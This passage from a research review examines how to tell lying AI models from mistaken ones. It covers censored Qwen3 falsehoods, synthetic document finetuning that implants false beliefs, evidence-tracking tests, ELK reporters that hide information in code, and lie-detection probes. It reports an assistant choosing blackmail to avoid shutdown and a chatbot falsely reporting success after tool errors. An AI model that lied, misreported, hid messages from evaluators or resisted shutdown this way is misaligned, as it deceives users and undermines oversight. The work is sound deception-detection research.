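| Answers that contradict at least one fact | 36.6% | 45.4% | 3.9% |
| Refusals | 6.4% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Facts stated in an average answer | 44.9% | 14.1% | 82.0% |
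| Over ten answers, facts stated more often than contradicted | 68.8% | 26.5% | 97.8% |
| Over ten answers, facts contradicted more often than stated | 22.2% | 43.8% | 0.8% |

GPT-4.1 mini has an advantage here because it supplied the facts, but the gap is far too large for that to be the only cause.

The Qwen3 models don't always repeat the same falsehood. When asked about the Uyghurs, for instance, they usually give a false account but occasionally give a true one. The last row is an upper limit on how many facts they contradict every time, because it also includes any fact that one answer contradicted and the other nine ignored. Answers can also differ without contradicting each other. Even GPT-4.1 mini omits facts from one answer that it includes in others.

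These averages don't show how consistent the models are on any one question. Suppose we record only whether an answer contradicts a reference fact, which 36.6% of Qwen3-32B's answers do. If it did this every time on 36.6% of the questions and never on the rest, every pair of answers to the same question would agree. If instead each answer to every question had a 36.6% chance of contradicting a fact, the share of agreeing pairs would be

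0.366² + 0.634² ≈ 0.54.

The true figure presumably lies somewhere in between. Casademunt and colleagues have released their transcripts, so anyone could work it out.

### How the researchers chose the questions

The figures also depend on which questions were in the set. Casademunt and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B 960 questions, five times each. GPT-4.1 scored a false answer as 0, a refusal as 50 and a true answer as 100. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for the test.

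The researchers explain that they preferred questions that draw a mixture of true and false answers over questions that the models always refuse. Their scoring puts questions that always draw false answers ahead of both, because they chose questions with the lowest average scores first. Five false answers average 0, three false and two true answers average 40, and five refusals average 50. An always-false question could still be left out if its subject had already reached the limit of ten questions.

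The selection makes falsehoods look more common than they would be across all sensitive questions. It could also make them look less consistent in later answers than when the researchers chose the questions. If Qwen3-32B answers a question falsely 70% of the time, it has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of giving five false answers in a row. If that happens, the question scores 0 and enters the set, but the next ten answers will probably include a few true ones.

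Casademunt and colleagues infer that the models know the truth partly from the fact that they sometimes tell it. If a model always answers a question with the same falsehood, we need other evidence to rule out ignorance.

### Do the censored models know better?

Casademunt and colleagues trained the models to be more honest in general, using examples that had nothing to do with the censored subjects. Before this training, Qwen3-VL-8B stated 26% of the facts more often than it contradicted them over ten answers. Afterward, the figure was 73%. The training data didn't contain these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier.

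Honesty training helped Qwen3-32B less, raising its share from 69% to 77%. Giving it examples of truthful answers on other subjects worked better and raised the share to 86%. The same method had large effects on three much bigger models:

| Model | Facts stated more often than contradicted, normally | With truthful examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 87.4% |
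| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 67.2% |

Casademunt and colleagues suggest that these methods may interfere with the censorship rather than teach honesty. Training on ordinary chat data also made the answers more truthful, and so did filling the conversation with unrelated chat. Either explanation requires the model to have the facts already. No method removed every falsehood, and after honesty training Qwen3-VL-8B still contradicted 20% of the facts more often than it stated them.

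The researchers also asked the models to judge their own answers. In one version they presented the answer as another model's work, and in the other they asked the model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate or biased. These are the shares of false and true answers that each model marked as false:

| Whose answer the model thinks it is judging | Qwen3-32B: false answers | Qwen3-32B: true answers | Qwen3-VL-8B: false answers | Qwen3-VL-8B: true answers |
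| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another model's | 80.9% | 8.3% | 95.5% | 29.0% |
| Its own | 77.6% | 27.0% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

When Qwen3-VL-8B judges an answer as another model's, it identifies nearly all the falsehoods. When it judges the answer as its own, it identifies about a fifth of them and rejects half of its true answers. The figures for true answers have wide margins of error, but the drop in falsehoods identified is far too large to be noise.

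An answer's accuracy doesn't depend on who wrote it, so authorship counts as a framing in the invariance test. A tester who varied the authorship would find that Qwen3-VL-8B contradicts itself, even on a question where its original false answer never changed.

The researchers also trained probes on statements about other subjects. Each statement appeared twice, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. These probes separated the models' true answers from their false ones with a balanced accuracy of 71% for Qwen3-32B and 83% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

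All this makes it reasonable to call many of these falsehoods lies. But a model trained on both state media and foreign reporting may instead have learned to produce both accounts without holding either to be true. Presenting an answer as another model's might then prompt it to compare the answer with foreign reporting. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, gives some evidence against this explanation. The model's written reasoning and final answer differed most on politically sensitive prompts, especially those that mentioned the Chinese government or called for mobilization. If the reasoning contains something that the answer leaves out, the model did more than pick one of two accounts at the start.

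### Teaching a model something false

Researchers can produce something closer to the mistaken system by controlling what a model reads. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a method called synthetic document finetuning:

1. They wrote a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true.
2. A language model wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages.
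3. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture.

Slocum and colleagues trained a model on fake documents supporting a false claim, mixed with web pages. They did this for 24 false claims, one at a time. The web pages and a marker at the start of each fake document kept the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. The researchers call the result a belief if the model uses the claim in other tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally like things it learned in the usual way.

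Researchers also tested whether models would use a false claim in other tasks. They asked a model given the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's equipment budget. Models trained on fake documents mostly relied on the false claim in tasks like these, but so did models that had only received it in their instructions. This test therefore can't show whether a model believes a claim or is just going along with it.

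Challenging the models revealed a difference between one trained on a falsehood and one only given it in its instructions. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents in which the amendment passed by 52% to 48%. They then told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer according to what it really believed. It repeated the false result. A model that had only been given that result in its instructions said that voters had defeated the amendment.

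The trained models also kept most of their false claims through a four-turn debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions, and longer reasoning made almost no difference. Search results giving the true account changed many of their answers, but search results giving the false account had a similar effect on the original model. This may only show that models readily accept what a search tool returns.

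How well the training worked depended mainly on how plausible the claim was:

| Kind of claim | Example | Did it take hold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Yes, and the strictest probes couldn't tell any of these claims from true ones |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Yes, and the strictest probes missed 3 of 5 |
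| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly, but the strictest probes could pick them out |
| Obvious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not, especially under scrutiny |

The last column mentions the strictest probes because an ordinary truth probe was too easy a test. It usually classified the implanted claims as true and the real facts as false, but it did the same for models that had only received the claims in their instructions. For the stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes specifically to find the false ones. They point out that a probe could succeed without the model disbelieving anything. For example, it could detect that the fake documents use words of surprise more often than normal web pages do.

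In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" showed up in a model's activations as it produced a statement. In models trained on documents about one false claim, these words showed up only weakly when the models stated that claim, but clearly when they stated other false claims. So the training hadn't simply made the models worse at recognising falsehoods in general.

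The training only partly worked for the claim about gravity. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the mistake in a passage that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. An invariance test that included both framings would catch this inconsistency. It would be less likely to catch the claim about the Kansas vote, which users are also more likely to believe.

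### Pretending and believing

A model that repeats what its training documents say might still be role-playing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that determining whether this kind of training has implanted a belief is much the same problem as determining what an ordinary model believes.

To test for pretence directly, Slocum and colleagues told an untrained model to pretend that a false claim was true. On several of their tests, it gave the false answer about as readily as the trained models did. They then described situations in which a wrong answer would do real harm. For the subtle errors and the earlier events, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the trained models. This is what we'd expect if the untrained model still represented the claim as false and the trained models didn't.

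*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compares two ways of teaching models the same 12 false facts. In the first, the training examples tell the model to assert the false fact. In the second, they describe a world in which it is true. By the paper's measure, most models trained the second way believed the false fact. For 11 of the 12 facts, models trained this way also showed less misalignment (bad behaviour that went well beyond the fact in question) than models told to assert it.

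Within each group, the more strongly a model still believed the truth, the more misaligned it tended to be. The correlation was 0.96 for the models told to assert the fact and 0.80 for the others, excluding a fact about Pluto in both cases. Twelve facts aren't many, and facts that are hard to dislodge may differ in other ways. The comparison between the two kinds of training is more convincing because it keeps the fact the same. It suggests that training a model to say something it disbelieves can have side effects that training it to be mistaken mostly doesn't. If so, a tester could find signs of a consistent lie in behaviour unrelated to the claim.

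Some models fall between pretending and believing. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained models to speak as historical figures and applied a truth probe to false claims that people of the time believed. On the probe's scale, 0 is typical of statements the model treats as false and 1 is typical of statements it treats as true. Training moved the false claims part of the way towards "true", to 0.43 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.36 for Qwen 3 8B. True claims from the period reached 0.86.

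The censored models and the models trained on plausible fake documents are further apart:

| | Censored Qwen3 models | Models trained on plausible fake documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked a plain question | A mixture of false answers, true answers and refusals | Mostly the false claim |
| Encouraged to be honest or to doubt themselves | More true facts, though many falsehoods remain | Mostly the false claim |
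| Asked to check the claim as someone else's | Usually recognise that it is false | Usually miss the error |

The left-hand column looks more like lying and the right-hand column more like a mistake, though neither fits perfectly. The censored models tell the truth too often to be consistent liars, and the evidence that the other models are sincere comes from tests designed by the people who trained them. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which reuses many of those tests, found that when models learned to cheat on their tasks, fake documents didn't stop them from becoming misaligned more generally. So a model can take in what its documents say without the new belief having the effect the researchers wanted.

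### Would different audiences hear different answers?

Researchers don't seem to have published a test that puts the same questions to either kind of model on behalf of different audiences. The closest experiments change the language of the questions. Changing the language doesn't alter the correct answer, so it counts as a framing, but it also gives the model a hint about who is asking.

Slocum and colleagues translated their questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The models were trained on the false claims only in English but repeated them just as often in the other four languages.

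The censored models are less uniform. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, compared several open-weight models' answers in English and Chinese. GLM-Z1, made by Zhipu, answered all 32 English questions accurately and in detail, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese it refused some questions, and its other answers leaned heavily towards the Communist Party's account. Two small Qwen3.5 models refused nothing and favoured the party's account in both languages. Their Chinese answers got the highest score on Frank's scale for favouring that account, a level that includes denying established facts.

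GLM-Z1 would therefore fail a test in two languages, while the Qwen3.5 models could pass it even though they mislead more people. The older Qwen3-8B refused a quarter of the Chinese questions, so the newer models in this family have also become more consistent. These results come from only 16 Chinese questions, all harshly worded, and another language model scored the slant of the answers. Frank found that such automated judges report political evasion two to three times as often as human raters.

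DeepSeek-R1 may be more like the Qwen3.5 models. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), its censorship persists across languages and carries over to models trained to imitate it. Casademunt and colleagues found that one such model, built on a Llama model, produced far fewer falsehoods than DeepSeek-R1, so the censorship seems to carry over only partly.

We can estimate how an audience-by-audience test would turn out if the audience made no difference. Qwen3-32B would score somewhere between 0.54 and 1, counting two answers as agreeing if both contradict the reference facts or neither does. For a model trained on fake documents, the score would depend on how thorough the training was. With one of the obvious errors, Slocum and colleagues got the false answer 80% of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, but only 50% of the time after equally long training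 on 2,000. If each audience had those chances of hearing the falsehood, the scores would be

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50.

More thorough training in the falsehood would raise the score, and a claim that took hold completely would score 1.

A low consistency score for Qwen3-32B wouldn't show that it treats audiences differently, because its answers also vary when the same person asks again. If the tester corrects for that variation, and Qwen3-32B misleads historians, students and officials equally often, she will find no difference between the audiences, just as she would with a model that tells them all that the Kansas amendment passed. The correction would therefore remove the low score, which was the only thing that made Qwen3-32B look suspicious.

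## Would checking answers against truth or evidence close the gap?

Casademunt and colleagues found Qwen3-32B's falsehoods by comparing its answers with a list of reference facts. That method works just as well on a model whose answers never vary, because the tester compares each answer with something other than the model's other answers. We can call that standard of comparison an anchor. The most obvious anchor is the truth, and another is the evidence available to the system.

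### Holding AI to the truth

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, argue that society should hold AI systems to truthfulness instead of honesty, by which they mean sincerity. A system that says nothing is truthful and sincere, so they also want systems to state truths when people ask for them.

One reason to prefer a truth standard is that nobody has to work out what a system believes. A developer could get around an honesty rule by building a lying system that nobody knows how to interpret, or by splitting the lie between several systems. Suppose the drug company uses one system to summarize trial reports and another to talk to patients. The first leaves out the liver damage, and the second sincerely repeats the summary. Evans and colleagues compare this to a company spokesperson who believes a statement that other staff know to be false. Under a truth standard,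 a regulator could hold the company responsible for the combined system if it could clearly have avoided the falsehood.

An honesty rule can also reward false beliefs. If a company profits from a false claim and its system is allowed to say only what it believes, the company gains by making the system believe the claim. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion". They warn that it could happen without anyone planning it, if training rewards both honesty and the false statement. A system might change its own belief just before making the statement.

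System C, which tells everyone that the trial found no liver damage, fails a truth check as soon as the tester looks up the trial report. The mistaken, lying and indifferent systems all fail equally, since they make the same false claim. This seems too strict for the mistaken system, and Evans and colleagues don't want to penalize every error. They propose that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised this.

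Whether a statement is negligent depends on what information was available to the system, not why it made the statement. If the full report was easy to find, the mistaken system was negligent to rely on the press release, so it gets the same verdict as the lying system. If the developer should have supplied the report and didn't, the developer may be responsible, just as if it had released a system that "knowingly" made the false statement. If nobody could have known about the damage at the time, the falsehood wasn't negligent.

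To measure negligence, evaluators could score each statement's accuracy from 0 to 1 and have a set of benchmark AI systems do the same. A statement is negligent if both scores fall below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the evaluators give the denial of liver damage 0.05. If the benchmark systems give it 0.1, the denial is negligent. If they give it 0.8, because they have also seen only the press release, the evaluators would excuse it.

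The evaluators could instead compare the denial with answers about the drug from other systems built for the same purpose. Evans and colleagues point out that this fails if all those systems have similar incentives and so give the same false answer. The comparison would then miss the falsehood because it would be the same across companies as well as audiences.

Averaging accuracy over many statements can also hide one serious lie. To prevent this, Evans and colleagues suggest scoring how bad each statement is as

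(1 − accuracy)ᵃ,

where a larger value of a gives more weight to clear falsehoods. With a = 1, ten half-truths with an accuracy of 0.5 add up to 5, while one flat lie with an accuracy of 0 counts as only 1. With a = 4, the half-truths add up to about 0.6 and the lie still counts as 1.

Checking answers against the truth takes much more work than comparing them with each other. If a system states a negligent falsehood once in 1,000 inputs, evaluators need thousands of inputs to measure the rate. An invariance test can save some of this work. Asking 1,000 questions for each of 100 audiences produces 100,000 answers, but if the answers to each question all match, evaluators only have to check 1,000 of them against the truth.

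### When the checker doesn't know the answer

A tester who can't see the trial report has two bad options. She can penalize every claim she can't verify, but then patients lose the benefit of system A, which tells everyone the truth about the damage. Or she can assume that such claims are true, but then C can lie freely. Evans and colleagues describe this problem for any AI system that understands a subject better than its evaluators. At the time, they thought a group of human experts could still do better than AI on almost all questions, but they expected that to change.

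They hoped that a system trained to be truthful on questions people can check might also be truthful on questions they can't, but called this very unclear. Evaluators could also use a trusted AI system to check an untrusted one, similar to how Tan and colleagues used a second model to find errors. However, the trusted and untrusted systems might share a misconception.

On questions nobody can settle, Evans and colleagues would treat overconfident statements as negligent but allow statements with suitable caveats. They would even allow a system to say that the Earth seems flat to it, if it adds that nearly all scientists disagree. A consistent liar could use this loophole to tell every patient, "It seems to me that the drug is harmless, although most liver specialists disagree." Evans and colleagues recognise that caveats might not protect some users from a skilled deceiver.

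They allow such statements partly because evaluators can be wrong, or can have political reasons for wanting a particular answer. An evaluator who accepted the Chinese Communist Party's account of Tiananmen would pass many of Qwen3-32B's false answers and mark its true ones as false. Letting systems tentatively disagree with the official answer gives some protection against this. It's hard to see how to stop liars from exploiting this rule without also penalizing systems that are right when their evaluators are wrong.

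### Changing the evidence

Evans and colleagues also suggest requiring a system to change its mind when evaluators show it contradictory evidence. This could be a separate test, which we can call evidence tracking. The tester keeps the question, audience and framing the same, changes the evidence, and checks whether the answer changes in the right direction.

Write the system's assertion as A(q, a, f, e), where e is the evidence in front of it. An invariance test varies a and f and requires the answer to stay the same. In an evidence-tracking test, the tester writes two versions of a trial report, e₁ with liver damage and e₂ without, and requires

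A(q, a, f, e₁) = "damage" and A(q, a, f, e₂) = "no damage".

C fails because it says "no damage" both times. The tester doesn't need to know what the real trial found, because she wrote both reports and knows which answer each supports.

This test can also catch the booking chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained, which often told users that a booking had succeeded after its tool returned an error. The tester can keep the user the same and change only whether the tool returns an error. If the chatbot reports success in both cases, its answer doesn't depend on the evidence.

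Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, uses similar conditions to define knowledge. On his account, a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and two further conditions hold:

- If it weren't true, she wouldn't believe it.
- If it were true, she would believe it.

When both conditions hold, her belief "tracks" the truth. Becker and Black note that Fred Dretske and Alvin Goldman had expressed the first condition, now usually called sensitivity, in slightly different forms in the 1970s. To test an AI, we can replace "believe" with "say", so we don't need to find out what the system believes.

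Nozick illustrates why the second condition matters with a person floating in a tank, whose operators stimulate his brain to make him believe he is in a tank. His belief is true, and he wouldn't hold it if he weren't in the tank. But the operators could just as easily have given him the opposite belief, so he doesn't know that he's in one.

A system can also be right by luck. Suppose it says that every drug damages the liver. It is right about this drug and would pass both an invariance test and a truth check on the question. It would fail an evidence-tracking test because it would still say "damage" after reading the report that shows no liver damage.

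Most philosophers now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*. One reason is that, under this requirement, George seems able to know that he has hands but not that he isn't a handless victim of a demon who makes him think he has them. If he were such a victim, he would still believe that he wasn't. This objection matters less for a test of AI, because the test doesn't have to define knowledge. A tester can reasonably require a system to detect liver damage in a report without also requiring it to detect a perfect forgery.

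Saul Kripke's objection is more relevant. In his example, Henry is driving past real barns and fake ones, which he can't tell apart. If the real barns are always red and the fakes always green, his belief that he sees a red barn is sensitive to the truth, even though he doesn't know that colour matters. Likewise, if the tester's reports of damage are all longer than her reports that mention no damage, a system could pass by responding to length. So she should change as little as possible between the two versions of a report.

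She should also check how the system reaches its answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives a version of Nozick's condition that holds fixed the method of forming the belief. If the system answers from one report alone but searches the web after reading the other, she can't tell from the two answers how it responds to reports.

A rival condition, safety, requires that a person's belief be true in all nearby possible situations in which they hold it. Safety would be too lenient here. If a drug is harmless and couldn't easily have been harmful, a system that calls every drug harmless meets the condition for that drug, but we still wouldn't want to ask it about the next one.

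### One bit of information isn't enough

We can measure how strongly a system's answers depend on a fact. Suppose that a drug is equally likely to damage the liver or not. Before hearing an answer, we have one bit of uncertainty. If an answer leaves us thinking that damage has probability p, the remaining uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

taking 0 log₂ 0 as 0. The information that the system provides is 1 minus the average remaining uncertainty. This assumes that we know how the system chooses its answers:

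| System | Says "damage" if there is damage | Says "damage" if there is none | Correct answers | Information | Tracking score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthful | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1 bit | 1 |
| Usually right | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.8 |
| Admits half of the damage | 50% | 0% | 75% | 0.31 bits | 0.5 |
| Always says "no damage" | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 bits | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits | 0 |
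| Always says the opposite | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 bit | −1 |

The system that always says the opposite provides as much information as the truthful one, although a patient who took its answers at face value would always be wrong. So the test has to measure direction as well as strength. The tracking score in the last column does this by subtracting the third column from the second:

P("damage" | damage) − P("damage" | no damage).

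A constant answer scores 0 whether it is true or false. The coin-tosser also scores 0 on average, but a quarter of the time it passes a single pair of reports by luck, saying "damage" for the right report and "no damage" for the other. Its chance of getting five pairs right is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand.

Evans and colleagues suggest a similar definition of an AI lie. They consider many situations close to the real one, with different facts or different knowledge available to the system and its developer. A false statement is a lie if, across these situations, what the system says correlates very strongly with what benefits it and very little with the facts. C's denial fits this definition if C would make it whatever the trial had found, and would stop if the denial no longer benefited it. A tester would therefore need to vary the incentives as well as the evidence. A system that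 always states the opposite of the truth fits less well, because its statements depend heavily on the facts.

### Rewarding answers that vary

The tester could check the direction because she wrote the reports. In the Alignment Research Center's diamond and faked video problem, nobody knows which answer is right. The centre offered prizes for solutions in 2022, and its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward a reporter for being sensitive to what is happening in the world.

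If a thief takes the diamond and fakes the video perfectly, an honest reporter says it's gone, while one that copies the viewer's beliefs still says it's safe. So a developer might reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the internal state of the AI's predictor changes.

The centre's counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers at random among stories that fit the video. Suppose a viewer would think the diamond is 90% likely to be safe. The reporter can use the numbers inside the predictor as a source of randomness, saying "safe" nine times in ten and "stolen" otherwise. Its answers change whenever the predictor's state changes, so it earns the reward, but the answers don't depend on whether a thief took the diamond.

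If the viewer thought the two stories equally likely, this reporter would be the coin-tosser in the table. Its answers vary as much as those of an honest reporter in a world where half of the diamonds are stolen, but they provide no information about the diamond, so rewarding variation can't distinguish the two. The trick may also be easy to learn, because the reporter only has to know what people would find plausible, not understand what the predictor has worked out.

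Other entrants proposed rewarding useful information instead. A second AI would use the reporter's answers for a task such as guessing the numbers inside the predictor. Random answers may not help much with this if the second AI has limited computing power. But the Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter could pass on information in code, for instance by choosing between two phrasings with the same meaning. Even without a code, a reporter that always said the opposite of the truth could be as useful as a truthful one, once the second AI learned to reverse its answers.

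The entrants could block simple codes by limiting how the reporter phrases its answers and requiring those answers to be consistent. The reporter might then hide its message in facts that nobody can check and don't affect the other answers, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The centre gave prizes to proposals that it could counter only with this kind of example, because it wasn't sure that a reporter could always hide information this way.

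Another prizewinning idea was to require that small changes in the world produce only small changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a thief attempts a series of burglaries, putting a screen in front of the camera faster each time. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so no viewer can see it. An honest reporter gives much the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but one that copies the viewer's beliefs switches from "stolen" to "safe". However, it is hard to decide which changes are small. If the predictor stores information as sentences, adding "not" barely changes its internal state but reverses the meaning.

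### Facts that the tester can't vary

Nobody can rerun the past to see what a system would have said if the trial had gone differently. A tester can change what the system reads about the trial, but a system that learned about the trial in training already has other evidence.

She could use synthetic document finetuning, the method that Slocum and colleagues tested, to train one copy of the system on documents in which the trial found damage and another on documents in which it didn't. This takes a new round of training for every fact. To reduce the training needed, Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on documents about thousands of facts, putting each document's fact in a marked section of the prompt, so that the model would learn to treat any fact placed there as something it already knew.

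They then inserted false facts that the model hadn't trained on. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B acted on the false fact without mentioning its source only 9% of the time. After training on 10,000 facts, it did so 86% of the time. For example, a trained model that read that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995 calculated that the company would be 28 years old in 2023. With a model like this, a tester could change "the trial found liver damage" to "the trial found none" by editing one line.

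But the tester would be examining a different model from the one patients use. In a scenario where an AI assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the larger Qwen3.6-27B chose blackmail in 121 of 240 runs. After the same kind of training, and more training to stop it mentioning the marked section, it did so in 33 of 240. Sutradhar and Roger weren't studying lies about drugs, but if this training can change a model's behaviour that much, it could also remove the lie the tester is looking for.

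### When a system is right not to change its answer

A system can also fail an evidence-tracking test because it doesn't trust the new evidence enough to change its answer. Suppose an honest system is 99% sure that the trial found damage, having read the real report and several discussions of it. The tester shows it a planted report that found none. If such a report is ten times as likely to exist when there was no damage, the odds of damage fall from 99 to 1 to 9.9 to 1, or about 91%, so the system should still say "damage". A system that started at 50% should fall to about 9% and say "no damage". The tester would learn more by asking both systems for probabilities, since even the first system's should fall.

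A system may also repeat what a document says without endorsing it. In another experiment, Sutradhar and Roger gave the original Qwen3-8B 80 false facts and sampled eight responses for each. The model went along with the false fact in 30% of responses, but did so without mentioning the prompt in only 8%. "According to the facts provided, the trial found no damage" is a claim about the document, so a tester shouldn't count it as a claim about the trial. In longer conversations, the model still held to the false fact after two challenges from users less than 1% of the time.

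The effect of training varied by model. After training on thousands of facts, Qwen3.6-27B followed a new fact about 90% of the time, but it followed one without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. It had mostly learned to do what the prompt implied.

One way to avoid the problem of trust is to use facts that the model has no reason to doubt. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) does this by making two copies of a passage, replacing the same name, number or date with a different invented value in each, and asking the same question about both. A separate condition uses passages edited to contradict something the model already answers correctly, such as the location of a famous landmark, and records whether it gives the new answer or the old one. With both conditions, a tester can distinguish a model that doesn't read the evidence from one that reads it but still gives its old answer.

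Models do often default to their stored knowledge. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave models problems that required combining a new assumption with stored knowledge. The models often ignored the assumption and used only stored knowledge. Simple further training didn't reliably fix this and often degraded their stored knowledge.

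Developers can make models follow evidence more closely by changing their initial training. Cohen and Lechtenbörger (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, trained models on text in which they had replaced the names of people, places and other entities, so that the models learned fewer facts about them. These models relied more on the documents they received, and when the documents were imperfect, they did better than standard models by up to 20–25% in relative terms. *Search From the Start* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a model trained to use search. When the researchers edited evidence to support a false value, the model shifted towards that value more than the comparison models did, but did worse on questions without documents.

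Following evidence too closely can be dangerous. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models medical evidence in which a word such as "toaster" replaced the name of the treatment. A probe trained to separate the names of real treatments from non-medical words was applied to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as it read, and after about six mentions it consistently classified "toaster" as a treatment. This might only mean that the model had understood how the text was using the word, and the result covers one word in one small model. But a model that would recommend a toaster as a treatment after reading a study that supported it would do very well on a test of whether its answers follow the evidence.

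A perfect score on planted reports could therefore come from an honest system or a gullible one. Nozick discusses a related case from Gilbert Harman. A dictator dies and the newspapers report it, but then all of them falsely deny it. Everyone who reads the denial believes it or no longer knows what to think. Those who believe each report in turn are following the evidence, but it leads them away from the truth. Similarly, if the drug company publishes a false retraction of its trial report, a system that tracks documents will sincerely tell every patient that the drug is harmless.

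### A liar with one exception

A system may track evidence on every subject except the one it lies about. Suppose it reports honestly on 999 drugs but denies that one other drug causes liver damage, whatever the evidence. Its average tracking score is 0.999. A tester who tries 50 of the 1,000 drugs at random has a 5% chance of including the one it lies about.

She'll do better if she asks who would benefit from a lie and starts with the company's own products. She could give the system the same report twice, once with the name of the company's drug and once with an invented name. If the system reports the liver damage for the invented drug and denies it for the real one, she has good reason to be suspicious. There might still be an honest explanation, since the system's answer could reflect later trials that found the real drug harmless. She should ask the system for its reasons and check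 them.

Evidence tracking can also help tell a mistake from a lie, which an invariance test couldn't do. The mistaken system had only read a press release. If the tester gives it the full report, it should start saying that the trial found damage. The lying system has already read the report, so seeing it again gives it no new reason to tell the truth. The indifferent system will probably keep giving its reassuring answer too.

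This works best when the person asking can't see the report. A liar gains little by denying the damage to someone who has the evidence, so the tester should put the report in the developer's instructions or have a tool return it, as in the booking experiment. Even then, the lying system may suspect a test, and it can admit the damage whenever it is shown the report and deny it in every other conversation. The mistaken system will do the same, because it learns about the damage from the report and, unless it can store memories, starts each new conversation knowing only the press release.

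## Can looking inside a model tell a lie from a mistake?

The mistaken system and the lying system can give the same answers in every conversation, but only the lying one has read the full trial report. If the lying system still stores what it read, a tester might find traces of the report inside the model that never show up in its answers.

A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, and recalculates the list in each of its layers before producing the next word. These numbers are called activations, and anyone who can run the model on their own computers can record them. Two models can have very different activations and both output "no", so internal states are the natural evidence to use when the answers match. They matter most on Fodor's view that beliefs are internal states. An interpretationist would treat them as one more clue to how the system will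 behave.

### What a probe measures

A tester can build a simple truth probe in four steps:

1. She collects statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", and labels each one true or false.
2. She runs each statement through the model and records the activations, φ, at one layer.
3. She adjusts a list of weights θ and a number b until p = σ(θ·φ + b) is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
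4. She checks the probe on statements that she didn't use in step 3.

Suppose she trains one probe for each system and then has both systems output the claim that the trial found no liver damage. If θ·φ + b is −3 for the lying system and 3 for the mistaken one, the scores are about 0.05 and 0.95. She can conclude that the lying system's activations resemble those it produces for statements she labelled false. To call the denial a lie, she also has to assume that this resemblance reflects what the system believes about the trial.

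That assumption can fail because other features often correlate with truth in the training statements. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight existing lie-detection probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, and many strongly tracked whether the model was following instructions or how likely its response was. The developer rewarded the lying system for denials, so the system's denial is both obedient and likely. A probe that learned either of these features could score the denial as truthful.

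The probe also gives a score for the indifferent system, which has no belief about the trial either way. A score near 0.5 might mean that the system has no view, or that the probe doesn't work on questions about livers.

### Choosing a probe by consistency

Step 1 requires the tester to know which statements are true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which doesn't need statements labeled true or false. They reasoned that truth has a structure few other features of a model are likely to share, since a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

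For a question such as "Did the trial find liver damage?", they write one version that ends in "Yes", x⁺, and one that ends in "No", x⁻. They record the activations for both. To stop the probe from simply reading the last word, they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". They then choose θ and b to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

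L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would accept a probe that always answers 0.5, so the second term penalizes a probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to 0. Here is the loss for some possible outputs:

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
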